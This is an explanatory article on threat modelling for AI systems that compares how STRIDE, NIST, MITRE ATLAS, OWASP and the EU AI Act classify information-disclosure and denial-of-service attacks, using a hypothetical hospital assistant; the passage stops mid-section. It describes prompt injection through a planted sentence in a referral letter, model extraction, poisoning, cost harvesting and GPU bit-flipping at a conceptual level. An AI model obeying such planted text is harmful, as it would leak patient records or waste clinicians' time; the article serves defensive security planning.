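# Threat modelling for AI systems: information disclosure and denial of service as attacker goals

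## What is a threat model, and what do confidentiality and availability mean for an AI system?

A threat model is a written description of a system's assets (the things its owner wants to protect), its possible attackers, their goals and abilities, and the parts of the system the owner assumes are trustworthy. Microsoft's engineers have worked on threat models for ordinary software since about 1999, and security teams now write them for machine-learning systems too, from image classifiers to chatbots. Some attackers want to learn the secrets a system holds, which is called information disclosure. Others want to stop the service or make it too slow to use, which is called denial of service.

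### Four questions

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, defines threat modelling as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about its security and privacy. It organises the work around four questions. Shostack (2024) explains how he arrived at their wording between 2006 and 2014 in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*.

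- What are we working on? Teams often answer with a data-flow diagram, a drawing of the programs, data stores and outside parties, with arrows for the data that moves between them. Shostack objects to the variant "What are we building?" because it draws a team into re-examining everything that already exists, where changes cost most.
- What can go wrong? The wording is loose on purpose. Executives and engineers can both answer it without first agreeing on what counts as a threat.
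- What are we going to do about it? A team can mitigate a risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. It can also decide to leave something out. Shostack imagines a company that gives up collecting pictures of identity cards at sign-up, since it would have to guard pictures that it never uses again.
- Did we do a good enough job? Shostack's own version has "a good job". He grants that the softer wording helps beginners, but finds it hard to say what would be good enough, and he wants teams to watch over the years whether testers and incident reports turn up fewer or milder problems.

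There is no settled way to judge the quality of a threat model, as Hernan, Lambert and colleagues acknowledged in *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article. They added that components which each resist a threat on their own may fail to resist it when combined into a larger system. In *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) tested a tool for modelling threats to AI, but had no perfect threat model for comparison. Security and data-science experts therefore wrote a reference model for a clinical-data platform, and participants tried to recreate it with the tool. The researchers concede that they cannot prove the reference model complete or correct. A threat model is best read as a record of what its authors considered, which others can check and dispute.

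### A hospital assistant and the path of one request

A hypothetical hospital gives its doctors and nurses an AI assistant. Its engineers built the assistant by further training a public language model on the hospital's clinical notes. They run it on GPUs rented from a cloud provider. GPUs are accelerators, chips that perform most of a model's arithmetic. The provider rents the same machines, and sometimes the same GPUs, to other customers, known as tenants.

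A doctor asks in her browser whether a patient can safely take a new blood thinner. The browser sends the question over an encrypted connection to the hospital's gateway, which checks her login. An application behind the gateway searches the patient-record database and retrieves relevant passages, such as the current drug list and the latest kidney tests. It then assembles a prompt from these passages, the doctor's question and the hospital's standing instructions to the model.

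The prompt goes to the inference server, the software in the provider's data centre that receives requests, schedules them on the GPUs and returns the model's outputs. The server splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds them in host memory, the working memory used by the machine's main processor. The tokens then cross an interconnect, a data channel between chips or machines. PCIe usually connects the processor to the GPU, and NVLink is Nvidia's faster link between GPUs.

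Each GPU has high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the same package as the chip. HBM holds the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training that the GPU combines with incoming data at every step. Suppose the hospital's model has 70 billion weights of two bytes each. They fill 140 gigabytes, which is too much for a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of HBM. The server spreads them over four such GPUs, which leaves 180 gigabytes for everything else.

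A model generates an answer in two phases. During the first, prefill, the GPUs process the prompt's tokens together. In every layer, they compute two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value, which the model uses to relate later tokens to earlier ones. The server stores the keys and values in HBM as the KV cache so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text for every new token. During the second phase, decode, the GPUs produce the answer one token at a time and add each new token's keys and values to the cache.

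The cache is large. Its size per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number,

where the 2 stands for key and value, and a head is one of several parallel sets of keys and values within a layer. With 80 layers, 8 heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number, each token takes 327,680 bytes. A prompt of 10,000 tokens, which a long patient history can reach, takes about 3.3 gigabytes. The remaining 180 gigabytes have room for 54 such prompts at most, and for fewer in practice, because other working data needs space as well.

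Prefill puts most of its load on the GPUs' arithmetic units, while decode spends much of its time waiting for memory. To produce one token for one user, the four GPUs must together read all 140 gigabytes of weights. If each GPU reads 3 terabytes a second, a step takes at least 12 milliseconds and a 500-token answer nearly six seconds. Inference servers therefore use batching, which runs each step for many requests at once so that they share one reading of the weights. Batching lowers the cost of each answer considerably, but it also makes the doctor's request compete with other users' requests for GPU time and memory, and their long prompts can delay her answer.

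The output tokens return along the same route, and the answer appears in the browser piece by piece. By then the patient's drug list, or numbers computed from it, has passed through the database, the application's memory, host memory and HBM, and perhaps into a log file. Hernan and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who can read an ordinary program's memory while it runs may not need to break into the database.

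### Trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a line in the system diagram where data passes between parts that the owner trusts to different degrees. The hospital's diagram needs at least these:

- between the browser and the gateway, because an attacker can send the gateway anything at all, with or without the hospital's web page;
- between the application and the patient-record database, because the application should fetch only what this doctor may see;
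- between the retrieved passages and the rest of the prompt;
- between the hospital's network and the provider's data centre, where people whom the hospital does not employ run the machines;
- between the hospital's work and that of other tenants on the same hardware.

The boundary inside the prompt has no close counterpart in older software, which treats untrusted input as data. A language model processes instructions and data in a single stream, so a sentence planted in a referral letter may work as an instruction. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* therefore treats prompt assembly as a separate security boundary. An assistant that can act needs more boundaries. In an exercise about a fictional platform with the records of ten million patients, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has students draw a separate boundary between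 the AI agent and each tool it calls.

Published threat models of similar systems tend to draw boundaries between software components. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) defines eight zones for a healthcare assistant: the user, the healthcare platform, external resources, the orchestrator, interaction with the language model, external communication, model management and data logging. None of the zone names distinguishes one tenant from another, or the host computer from its GPUs. An analyst who reused the list for the hospital would have no obvious place to consider what another tenant on the same GPU could read or block.

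Where the boundaries are drawn matters because analysts look hardest at whatever crosses them. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), which also studies a healthcare assistant, counts every flow across a boundary as a possible attack path. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment* also assumes that flows inside a boundary are secure, since the parts trust each other. Hernan and colleagues would spend more effort on the exposed flows but still examine the internal ones, because a designer may have drawn the boundary wrongly or may later move a database to another machine. Their approach suits rented hardware, where the provider can rearrange the machines without the hospital noticing.

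The diagram should also cover the model's training. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) include training data stores and the machines that host them in the scope of the threat model. Von der Assen and colleagues advise including data collection in the diagram even when a team uses a model that someone else trained. The hospital's diagram should therefore show the clinical notes used for its extra training and the outside party that supplied the original model.

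### The security properties and STRIDE

Once the diagram is drawn, the analyst can ask what may go wrong, and needs names for what the owner could lose. Confidentiality means that only authorised parties can learn a given piece of information. Integrity means that nobody has altered data, models or outputs without authority. Availability means that authorised users get timely and reliable access to the service.

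US hospitals must by law ensure the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic patient data, under the federal rules in *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2003), published in the eCFR, the online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations. An AI system also holds other secrets, such as model weights, which may be worth stealing even if they reveal nothing about any patient. Model weights fit the wider sense of confidentiality in the US statutory definition of information security, published on govinfo, which includes protecting proprietary information.

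Availability depends on time. The *availability* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects definitions from many government documents, several of which require timely access or access within an acceptable period. NIST's *denial of service (DoS)* entry includes delaying time-critical operations, which may mean a delay of milliseconds or hours, depending on the service. If a doctor asks an assistant about a bleeding patient and the answer takes ten minutes, the assistant has failed the doctor even though every server is running. The same delay may not matter for a discharge letter due the next morning.

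STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat, covers threats to both confidentiality and availability. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) introduced it at Microsoft in *The threats to our products*, and Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Tool threats* still lists the same six. Hernan and colleagues matched each kind of threat with the property that guards against it. The hospital examples here are illustrations.

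| STRIDE category | Property at stake | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication: the system knows who a user is | An outsider logs in with a doctor's stolen password |
| Tampering | Integrity | An intruder changes a dose in a patient's record |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation: users cannot deny what they did | A clerk looks up a neighbour's file and no log shows it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Another tenant reads patient data left in GPU memory |
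| Denial of service | Availability | An attacker fills the inference server's queue with long prompts |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation: users can do only what the owner allows | A nurse's account acquires an administrator's rights |

Different threat categories apply to different elements of the diagram. In Hernan and colleagues' scheme, information disclosure and denial of service threaten every data flow, data store and running program, while only spoofing and repudiation apply to the people and outside systems at the edges. The analyst therefore has to ask who could read and who could block each element inside the diagram, including the interconnect (a flow), the KV cache (a store) and the inference server (a program).

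Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* cautions that the categories overlap considerably. For example, the outsider with the stolen password has spoofed a doctor and will probably go on to read records. Hernan and colleagues describe an attack that removes an entry from a list of authorised computers, so that a salesperson can no longer submit sales. They classify it as tampering, acknowledge that others might call it denial of service, and tell readers not to worry much about the terminology. The hospital only needs to include each threat somewhere on its list, with the harm written beside it. Researchers have since built more formal classifications for attacks on AI.

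### What the hospital has to protect

Microsoft advises teams to begin with assets and only then turn to attacks. In the method of von der Assen and colleagues the user names a key asset and a key property, such as data and confidentiality, before drawing anything. The hospital's secrets are:

- the weights, or at least the changes that the hospital's own training made to the public model;
- the training data, which here consists of clinical notes, and which a model may partly reveal in its answers;
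- the prompts, including both the doctors' questions and the hospital's standing instructions;
- the retrieved patient records;
- the credentials, such as the application's database password and its key for the provider's service.

The services that must stay up are the gateway with its login check, the search of patient records, and the inference server with its GPUs. The record database must also stay up, both because the assistant depends on it and because doctors use it directly. If only the assistant fails, staff can still read the records themselves, but an attack that overloads the database removes both the assistant and this obvious substitute. The eCFR rules call for hospitals to assess how critical each application and data set is as part of their emergency planning, and that assessment is the right place to identify this dependency.

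### Describing the attacker

"A hacker" is too vague a description to plan against, because an attacker's goal, access, knowledge and resources can vary separately. An analyst who doesn't consider them separately may prepare for an unrealistic attacker. Researchers categorise these attributes slightly differently. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) uses knowledge, capabilities and goal, where capabilities cover what the attacker can alter. *SoK* (2026), a study of attackers who cooperate, also separates access to the model and its training data, and writes each attacker as a tuple, or ordered list.

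Access is the attacker's position in the diagram. A nurse with an account has only query access, the ability to send inputs to the model and see its outputs. Another tenant has no account with the hospital but runs programs on the same hardware. An administrator at the provider may be able to reach the host memory. Marshall and colleagues observed that many attacks on machine learning begin with legitimate query access, so requiring a login does not rule them out. Access can also change how serious a threat is. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rates an attack that wastes a model's tokens as more severe in a scenario where the attacker needs no privileges than in one where the attacker needs high privileges.

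Knowledge is what the attacker already understands about the system. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) distinguishes white-box attacks, which exploit internal information about the model, from black-box attacks, which probe the system from outside without it. Real attackers often have partial knowledge. Someone who attacks the hospital, for example, may well know which public model its engineers started from without having the final weights. *Towards more Practical Threat Models* notes that research tends instead to treat knowledge and capabilities as either present or absent.

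Resources are money, time, skill and computing power. They determine how many queries an attacker can send and whether she can rent a place on the hospital's hardware. Attackers who might fail alone can also pool what they have. The tuples in *SoK* allow an analyst to combine two attackers into one, for example a clerk who knows when a certain patient's record will be open and a tenant who can watch the shared GPU at that moment.

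### What the owner can undo

Once a secret leaks, no one can take it back. If a copy of a patient's psychiatric notes leaves the hospital, no one can be sure how many more copies exist, and the hospital cannot replace the patient's history as it could a stolen password. Changing the password makes the old one useless, but it does not undo the disclosure of anything the intruder has already read. Training a new model after someone steals the weights does not stop the stolen copy from working.

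An interrupted service can usually be restarted, and Kohnfelder and Garg's definition of denial of service refers to making a system temporarily unavailable or unusable. They thought a product team could in many cases reasonably leave such threats unaddressed if it identified them and gave its reasons. They were writing about Microsoft's general-purpose products, and a hospital has less latitude. The eCFR rules require it to keep backups and to have plans for restoring lost data and continuing critical processes in an emergency. The rules can't require a hospital to undo a disclosure, because leaked data can't be made confidential again. They do require contractors to report breaches to the hospital, which lets it warn patients and limit further damage.

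Restoring the service does not always repair the harm done while it was down. Hernan and colleagues remarked that blocking a company's sales-reporting server on the last day of a quarter could have a material effect on the business. An outage at a hospital can do worse harm. If the assistant is down and the doctor cannot check the blood thinner against the patient's other drugs, she may prescribe it anyway, and restoring the server an hour later will not help if the patient has already begun to bleed. The risk depends largely on whether she can get the same facts elsewhere, such as from the record itself or a pharmacist on call. If the attacker has also destroyed records that have no backup, restarting the machines will not restore the full service.

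## How do the main frameworks classify attacks that steal information and attacks that deny service?

The hospital's analyst will want to check her list of threats against those that several organisations publish for AI systems. Some of these frameworks group attacks by the security property that an attack breaks, some by the attacker's successive steps, and some by the weakness in the software, so the same attack can appear under information disclosure in one framework and beside denial of service in another.

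### The NIST taxonomy

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, set out the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, whose reference number is AI 100-2 E2025. They treat predictive AI, such as an image classifier, separately from generative AI, such as the hospital's language model. Within each they classify an attack by the stage at which it happens and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive AI they define three goals:

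- **Availability breakdown** is deliberate interference that disrupts other users' timely and reliable access to the system.
- **Integrity violation** is interference that makes the system work against its purpose and produce the predictions the attacker wants.
- **Privacy compromise** is the leakage of restricted or proprietary information, including details of the training data, the weights or the model's architecture.

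For generative AI they add misuse, where the attacker gets round the restrictions that a developer has placed on a model.

The second axis is capability. Attackers may control part of the training data, the inputs to the finished model, the model's parameters or the source code. Under a "label limit", they can insert training examples but cannot choose the labels. An attacker who controls training data or parameters can ruin the model for everyone. An attacker with only query access can still try an energy-latency attack, which uses inputs chosen to make the model take far more computation or time than normal. Query access is also enough for many privacy attacks, such as model extraction, which recovers a model from its responses, and membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in the training data. At the hospital, an attacker with a nurse's stolen login could therefore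 try to steal information or deny service, so the analyst has to examine the gateway for both.

The third axis is the attacker's knowledge. Vassilev and colleagues place a range of gray-box attackers between white-box and black-box attackers. One may know the architecture but not the parameters, like an outsider who has identified the hospital's public model. Another may know the parameters but not the training data. They regard black-box attacks as the most practical, because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have, and white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case. The hospital therefore can't assume that an outsider could repeat a successful white-box attack from a published study.

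Many attacks serve more than one goal. Prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that the model follows as an instruction, appears under all four goals for generative AI. A sentence planted in a referral letter might make the assistant reveal another patient's record, or might make it run pointless searches until the doctor gives up. The analyst has to decide what the attacker wants from the sentence before she can classify it, and she may need to list it under two goals.

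The index of attacks also omits energy-latency attacks under generative AI. It lists them under predictive AI, although long answers from a language model take a lot of computation to produce. The omission may be an oversight, because in June 2025 NIST posted a notice on its web page for Vassilev and colleagues' report about an error on the page that contains these entries. The hospital's analyst should add the attack to her list either way.

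### Why NIST writes "privacy" and leaves out the platform

Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that security engineers would call the third goal a loss of confidentiality. They kept the term "privacy" because researchers who study attacks on machine learning already used it for both attacks that reveal a model's weights or architecture and attacks that reveal its training data.

They use "data confidentiality" in a narrower sense, to mean protecting data during training. Cryptographic methods can keep training data and parameters secret throughout training, but the finished model may still reveal them in its answers. If the hospital encrypts its clinical notes during training, the assistant could still repeat a passage from a note when a user later asks a question, even though nobody has broken the encryption. Using a separate term for this kind of leak helps analysts remember that encrypting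 the data store does not prevent it.

The word "privacy" can also mislead. A manager who reads "privacy compromise" will probably think of harm to patients, but theft of the weights may harm only the hospital. The label may even determine who responds. Marshall and colleagues, in their guidance for Microsoft's engineers, call membership inference "a privacy issue, not a security issue" and leave the response to privacy staff. At the hospital, proof that someone's notes were in the training data would reveal that the person had been a patient there. But the defences include limits on what users may ask and what the model returns, which security engineers would normally build.

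Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leave attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. A flaw in a server's memory protection, for example, can exist whether or not the server runs a model. This division avoids repeating a large body of existing work, but it also separates attacks that cause the same loss. The analyst can find an outsider's reconstruction of the hospital's model from its answers under model extraction, but she won't find an entry for an administrator at the cloud provider who copies the model's weights from host memory.

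An analyst who relied on this taxonomy alone might prepare for attacks on a model's learning and overlook attacks on the software beneath it. Marshall and colleagues judged in 2019 that the software was still easier to compromise, though they gave no measurements. Attacks through shared hardware are especially easy to miss, because none of the capabilities in the taxonomy describes a tenant who runs programs on the same GPU, and a general cybersecurity catalogue may not cover what a KV cache contains.

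### Two adaptations of STRIDE

Marshall and colleagues give each attack on machine learning a "traditional parallel", often one of the STRIDE categories, so that security engineers can relate it to something they know. Model inversion, which reconstructs private training data, corresponds to covert information disclosure. Inputs that cause random misclassification correspond to a temporary denial of service, as do inputs that overwhelm administrators with false alarms.

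The entry for model stealing is more tentative, giving both "read-only tampering" and information disclosure as parallels and ending with a question mark. Information disclosure fits better, because tampering means altering something and stealing a model leaves the owner's copy unchanged.

One of their examples shows that a denial of service can affect only some users. Trolls use certain words until a moderation system learns to ban those words, and the system then locks out legitimate users whose names match one. The service works for everyone else, so overall uptime would look normal. None of the eleven entries, however, describes an input that makes a model slow or expensive to run.

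Mauri and Damiani, in *STRIDE-AI*, a method published in 2021, kept the six STRIDE threats but rewrote the properties behind them for machine learning. A model has confidentiality, in their definition, if using it exposes nothing except its input and output. They make this more precise for training data. Let *f* be the training set, *e* any entry in it, and *F* the model trained on *f*. Replace *e* with a random entry *r*, which gives the set

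*f* − {*e*} + {*r*},

and train a second model, *F′*, on that. The first model is confidential if someone who observes *F* can infer only as much about *e* as someone who observes *F′*. In hospital terms, the engineers swap one patient's note for a random one and retrain. If questioning the original model reveals more about that patient than questioning the new one, the original leaks. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each new item by finding the most similar training item, fails the test completely because it has to carry its training data with it.

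This definition sets a demanding and fairly clear standard for the clinical notes, but it gives the doctor's question much less protection because it exempts the model's input and output. A separate property, authorisation, restricts who may send inputs and receive the corresponding outputs. Authorisation protects the answer, but its wording does not cover an eavesdropper who reads only the question. The hospital therefore has to add the secrecy of prompts as a separate requirement.

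Mauri and Damiani define availability as computing useful outputs, "clearly distinguishable from random noise". The definition has no time limit, so a good answer that arrives too late to help a doctor would still satisfy it.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI called ATLAS. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) explains that traditional cybersecurity models remain essential but don't fully capture the attack paths that AI adds. The July release of *ATLAS* (MITRE, 2026) has sixteen tactics. Each tactic is something an attacker tries to achieve during an operation, and techniques are the methods for achieving it. The Exfiltration tactic comes closest to the goal of stealing information, and the Impact tactic comes closest to the goal of denying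 service.

Exfiltration is the theft of AI artefacts or other information about the system. Its techniques include extraction through a model's query interface and theft "via traditional cyber means", for which MITRE refers readers to ATT&CK, its older catalogue of ordinary attacks. The tactic therefore covers both the outsider who reconstructs the hospital's model and the administrator who copies the weights, but it doesn't cover every loss of confidentiality. MITRE classifies obtaining the application's database password under Credential Access, and gathering patient files before sending them out under Collection. An analyst who reads only the Exfiltration column may miss secrets that an attacker has learned but not yet sent out of the network.

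MITRE's Impact category covers attacks on both availability and integrity. MITRE defines it as manipulating, interrupting or destroying AI systems and data, or eroding confidence in them, and adds that attackers may use these techniques as cover for a confidentiality breach. This is useful to anyone who lists theft and outages separately, because while the hospital's engineers are trying to revive an inference server flooded with requests, fewer people are watching the database.

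MITRE lists separate techniques for denying service and for wasting the victim's money. Denial of AI Service means degrading or shutting down a service with a flood of requests or with inputs that need heavy, useless computation. In Cost Harvesting, the attacker drives up the victim's bills by sending many simple queries or a few expensive ones, or by planting text that makes an AI agent do unnecessary work. MITRE distinguishes Cost Harvesting from hijacking, where attackers use the victim's computing power for their own purposes.

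The two techniques overlap, since MITRE's description of Cost Harvesting includes delays and outages for legitimate users. The effect depends partly on how the victim has set up its servers. If the hospital rents a fixed set of four GPUs, a burst of computationally heavy queries fills the queue and doctors wait. If it lets the provider add GPUs automatically, the doctors may notice nothing and the hospital receives a large bill. Since the same traffic can cause either outcome, the analyst should record both and consider which one her configuration makes more likely.

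MITRE also rates each technique's maturity as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized, where Realized means that attackers have used it in real incidents. Model extraction is Realized, Denial of AI Service is Demonstrated and Cost Harvesting is only Feasible. These ratings describe the evidence that a technique works, not how often it happens or how much harm it does.

### OWASP's categories

OWASP (2026), a foundation that publishes free security guidance for software developers, released the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August 2026. Some of the ten risks it lists for applications built on large language models are causes, such as prompt injection, and others are consequences, such as data disclosure. If a planted sentence in a referral letter makes the assistant reveal a patient's record, the incident counts as both prompt injection and data disclosure.

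Several entries in the OWASP list cover confidentiality. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes Sensitive Information Disclosure as the exposure of confidential, regulated, privileged or proprietary data through an unauthorised channel. Hidden Context Exposure broadens an entry that used to cover only a model's standing instructions. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that it now also includes descriptions of the tools a model can call, retrieved policy text and anything else in the prompt that users don't see. A password left in that hidden text is itself a case of Sensitive Information Disclosure. OWASP advises designers to assume that users can discover the hidden context, so the hospital's engineers should keep passwords out of it.

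OWASP places most attacks on availability under Unbounded Consumption, an entry it once called Denial of Service. According to Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, the 2025 edition widened the entry to include "denial of wallet", the deliberate inflation of a company's computing costs. Invicti describes the 2026 edition as emphasising attacks that cost the attacker almost nothing but make the operator pay for a great deal of computation. The entry also covers copying a model through queries, a danger SC Media had already listed under Unbounded Consumption in a series on the 2025 edition.

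An appendix to the 2026 edition maps the ten risks to nine outside frameworks. Invicti's list of the nine includes ATLAS and two NIST documents, but not the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. The following table compares how the main frameworks treat four attacks.

| Attack | Vassilev and colleagues | Marshall and colleagues | MITRE | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning that ruins a model's accuracy | Availability breakdown | Denial of service | Training Data Poisoning | Data and Model Poisoning |
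| Copying a model through queries | Privacy compromise | Tampering or information disclosure | Extract AI Model | Unbounded Consumption |
| Running up the operator's bill | Availability breakdown, if the attacker uses energy-latency inputs | No entry | Cost Harvesting | Unbounded Consumption |
| Breaking into a server and copying the weights | Outside the taxonomy | Exploiting software dependencies, if that was the way in | Exfiltration via Cyber Means | Probably Sensitive Information Disclosure |

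### A model that answers but is useless

Suppose an attacker slips misleading notes into the hospital's training data, and the retrained assistant gives wrong answers to most questions. Vassilev and colleagues count this kind of poisoning as an availability attack, even though the servers run normally and every answer arrives on time. If the attacker had spoiled only the answers about one drug, they would call it targeted poisoning and an integrity violation, because the distinction depends on how much of the model's work the attacker ruins.

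Mauri and Damiani's definition leads to the same result, because the model no longer produces useful outputs. Marshall and colleagues also compare indiscriminate poisoning to denial of service, and rate it Important, a step below the Critical rating they give targeted poisoning. MITRE does not separate the two, and puts targeted errors, general degradation and hidden backdoors into a single technique, Training Data Poisoning.

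A good argument for the availability label is that doctors want a reliable assistant, and a running server that gives bad advice doesn't provide one. An analyst who accepts the label will measure answer quality as well as uptime, for example by sending the assistant test questions with known answers every hour.

The label can also lead engineers to the wrong response. An engineer who hears "availability attack" will check response times, which are normal, and may restart the server, which reloads the same damaged model. The hospital needs to restore a clean earlier version of the model or retrain it. The danger to patients also depends on what the damaged model produces. If the assistant produces gibberish, the doctor will turn to the patient's record, much as she would in an outage, but she may prescribe a wrong dose if it looks plausible. Mauri and Damiani's comparison with random noise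 fits the gibberish well. For the plausible wrong dose, the analyst should also record an integrity threat, however the NIST taxonomy classifies the attack.

### A stolen model under "Unbounded Consumption"

OWASP groups outages, huge bills and copied models together because all three arise when an application lets someone run too many inferences without control. The grouping looks odd to anyone who starts from security properties, since an outage is a loss of availability, a huge bill is a financial loss and a copied model is a loss of confidentiality. However, the same defence can work against more than one of them. An attacker who copies a model usually collects many of its answers and trains another model to imitate them, so request quotas can hinder that attacker as well as one who wants to exhaust the GPUs. This makes the grouping practical for a developer with limited time to improve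 the gateway, because a single piece of work reduces several risks.

It becomes misleading when the analyst uses it to decide whether the work is finished. The 2026 edition calls for spending caps and for limits on tokens as well as requests. These can keep costs down while an attacker, who may be a paying customer, slowly copies the model within the quota, perhaps through several accounts. A dashboard built to detect excessive consumption shows nothing unusual, because each request is affordable and the service keeps running normally.

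Some defences against copying a model do not lower the computing bill. Marshall and colleagues recommend rounding the confidence values a model returns, which show how certain it is of each answer, because rounded values give an attacker less information for copying the model. Rounding does not change what the computation costs.

The hospital also can't undo the copying of its model the way it can restore service after an outage. An analyst who uses OWASP's list should therefore split Unbounded Consumption into at least two entries in her threat model, one for service and cost and one for the secrecy of the weights. She should test the defences for each separately.

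### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Classifications gain legal weight when lawmakers write them into duties. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers.

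Article 15(5) requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to make a model err, and "confidentiality attacks or model flaws". It does not list denial of service or cost exhaustion. It does list data poisoning, the one attack that Vassilev and colleagues classify under availability even though the server still responds.

The list is a minimum. The paragraph opens with a broader duty for high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their "use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Article 3 defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and a system that doesn't respond has lost that ability. The duty probably covers an energy-latency attack, since it exploits a weakness in how the model uses computation. A flood of ordinary requests is a harder case, because a regulator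 would have to treat the lack of a request limit as a vulnerability. It is also unclear whether a customer who overloads the service from a valid account counts as an unauthorised third party.

Article 15(4) also addresses availability, by requiring systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The paragraph doesn't mention attackers. Backups can help with both accidental and deliberate failures, but preparing for accidents is not enough to stop an attacker who chooses the cause. For example, an input that crashes the main inference server will also crash an identical spare. A provider who wants Article 15 to cover denial of service has to read the two paragraphs together and test the backup against a deliberate attack.

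## Which parts of the machine belong in the threat model?

The NIST taxonomy leaves attacks on the underlying platform to other catalogues, so the hospital's analyst has to decide which hardware and system software to examine. The choice depends on the attacker's access as well as the hardware. A thief with only a nurse's password can't reach a memory module in a locked data centre, but an administrator at the provider may be able to read its contents remotely.

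### Where the attacker is

Four positions cover most cases:

- A remote customer, such as a thief who uses a nurse's password, has only query access.
- A fellow tenant runs programs on the same hardware.
- A cloud operator controls the host's operating system, network and storage. The position includes the provider's administrators and any intruder who has taken over their accounts.
- A person with physical access, such as a repair technician, can touch the machines but may have no password for them.

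An attacker may start in one position and reach another. Suppose the thief uses prompt injection to make the assistant call a software library that has a bug. If the bug lets her run a program on the GPU, she is now in the position of a tenant. Her program could then read the same rows of memory repeatedly, which can disturb the electrical charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there. An analyst who examined only the application, the software libraries or the memory chips would see one step of this attack and might judge it harmless.

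The last step has some experimental support. University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes GPUHammer, an attack that flips bits in the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000. The researchers found that flipping one bit in a weight's exponent, the part of the number that sets its scale, could massively reduce a model's accuracy. The A6000 uses GDDR6 memory, while the hospital's GPUs use HBM, so the result doesn't establish that the attack would work on the hospital's GPUs.

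The scope also depends on whose secrets the analyst is protecting. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes a model owner who wants to keep the weights secret and a data owner who wants to keep the inputs and outputs secret, each without having to trust the other parties. The hospital owns both its trained model and its patient data, so one threat model can cover both. If it instead ran a model whose weights another company wanted to keep secret, that company would have to treat the hospital as a possible attacker.

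### Nine parts and four attackers

The table below applies the four positions to the hospital's machines, assuming ordinary rented GPUs with no hardware protection against the operator. "Trusted" means the analyst relies on the part to resist this attacker, so a flaw there would undermine her conclusions. "Disclosure" and "denial" mark the attacks she should examine, and "both" means she should examine both. "Excluded" marks an attack she knows about but leaves out for a stated reason. The entries are judgements about what each position allows, and researchers have not necessarily demonstrated every attack.

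| Part | Remote customer | Fellow tenant | Cloud operator | Person with physical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip memory | Trusted | Both | Both | Denial; disclosure excluded |
| HBM | Denial | Both | Both | Denial; disclosure excluded |
| Host memory | Denial | Both | Both | Both |
| PCIe | Trusted | Both | Both | Both |
| Links between accelerators | Trusted | Both | Both | Both |
| Network | Denial | Both | Both | Both |
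| Storage | Both | Denial | Both | Both |
| Inference server | Both | Denial | Both | Denial |
| Management controllers | Trusted | Both | Both | Both |

The remote customer can fill HBM and host memory with long prompts, but she can't read either one directly. Anything she learns must come through the inference server or the assistant's searches of stored records, which is why those two rows are marked "both" in her column.

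The tenant's column depends on how the provider divides its machines. If the hospital rents whole machines, no other tenant can compete with it for HBM or PCIe while the assistant is running. The analyst still has to ask whether the provider clears the memory before renting the machine to the next customer. The entry for the inference server is only "denial" because another tenant has no account on the server but may slow it down by competing for the hardware it runs on.

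With physical access, a technician can pull out a disk or a host memory module and take it away. Reading HBM or on-chip memory requires opening the GPU's package and probing it, so the analyst excludes that attack if the provider guards the building and logs every visit. She can't exclude denial of service in the same way, because unplugging a machine takes no skill.

Every entry in the operator's column is "both" because an administrator can load a different driver, attach debugging tools or switch off the power. The analyst can still trust the operator with one property and not the other. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, written for its confidential-computing products, lists the platform operator as trusted for availability but not with unencrypted weights, model keys or decrypted memory. This division makes sense for an honest company, which loses customers when its service stops, but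 less sense for an intruder using an administrator's account, who may want an outage.

### Four designs that trust only the chip

Hardware researchers have tried to add a trusted part to the operator's machine by designing accelerators that keep data secret even from the operator. Each design comes with a statement of its trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold.

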